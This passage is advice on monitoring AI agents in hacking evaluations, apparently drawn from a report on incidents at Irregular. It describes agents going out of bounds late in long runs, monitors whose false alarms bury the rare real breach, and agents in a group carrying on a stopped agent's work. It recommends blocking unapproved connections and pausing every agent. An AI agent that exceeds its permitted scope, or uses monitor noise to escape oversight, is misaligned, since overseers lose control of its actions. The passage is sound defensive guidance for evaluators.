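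**Evaluators should monitor agents while they are running.** Irregular's incidents usually happened late, after hundreds of turns, so checking only the start of each run would have missed most of them. Hacking tests like Irregular's are harder to monitor than most because most monitoring software also flags the attacks that agents are permitted to make. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 goes out of bounds, and a monitor catches every such run but also flags 1 percent of the others. In 10,000 runs it will raise about 101 alarms, of which only one will be real, and staff who have already dismissed 50 false alarms may well dismiss that one too.

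A simpler signal is any attempt to connect to an address that isn't on the approved list. In a properly closed test, the software can block the connection, pause the agent and call a person, without judging whether the action looks malicious. When agents work as a group, the software should pause all of them, because the others may otherwise continue the stopped agent's work.
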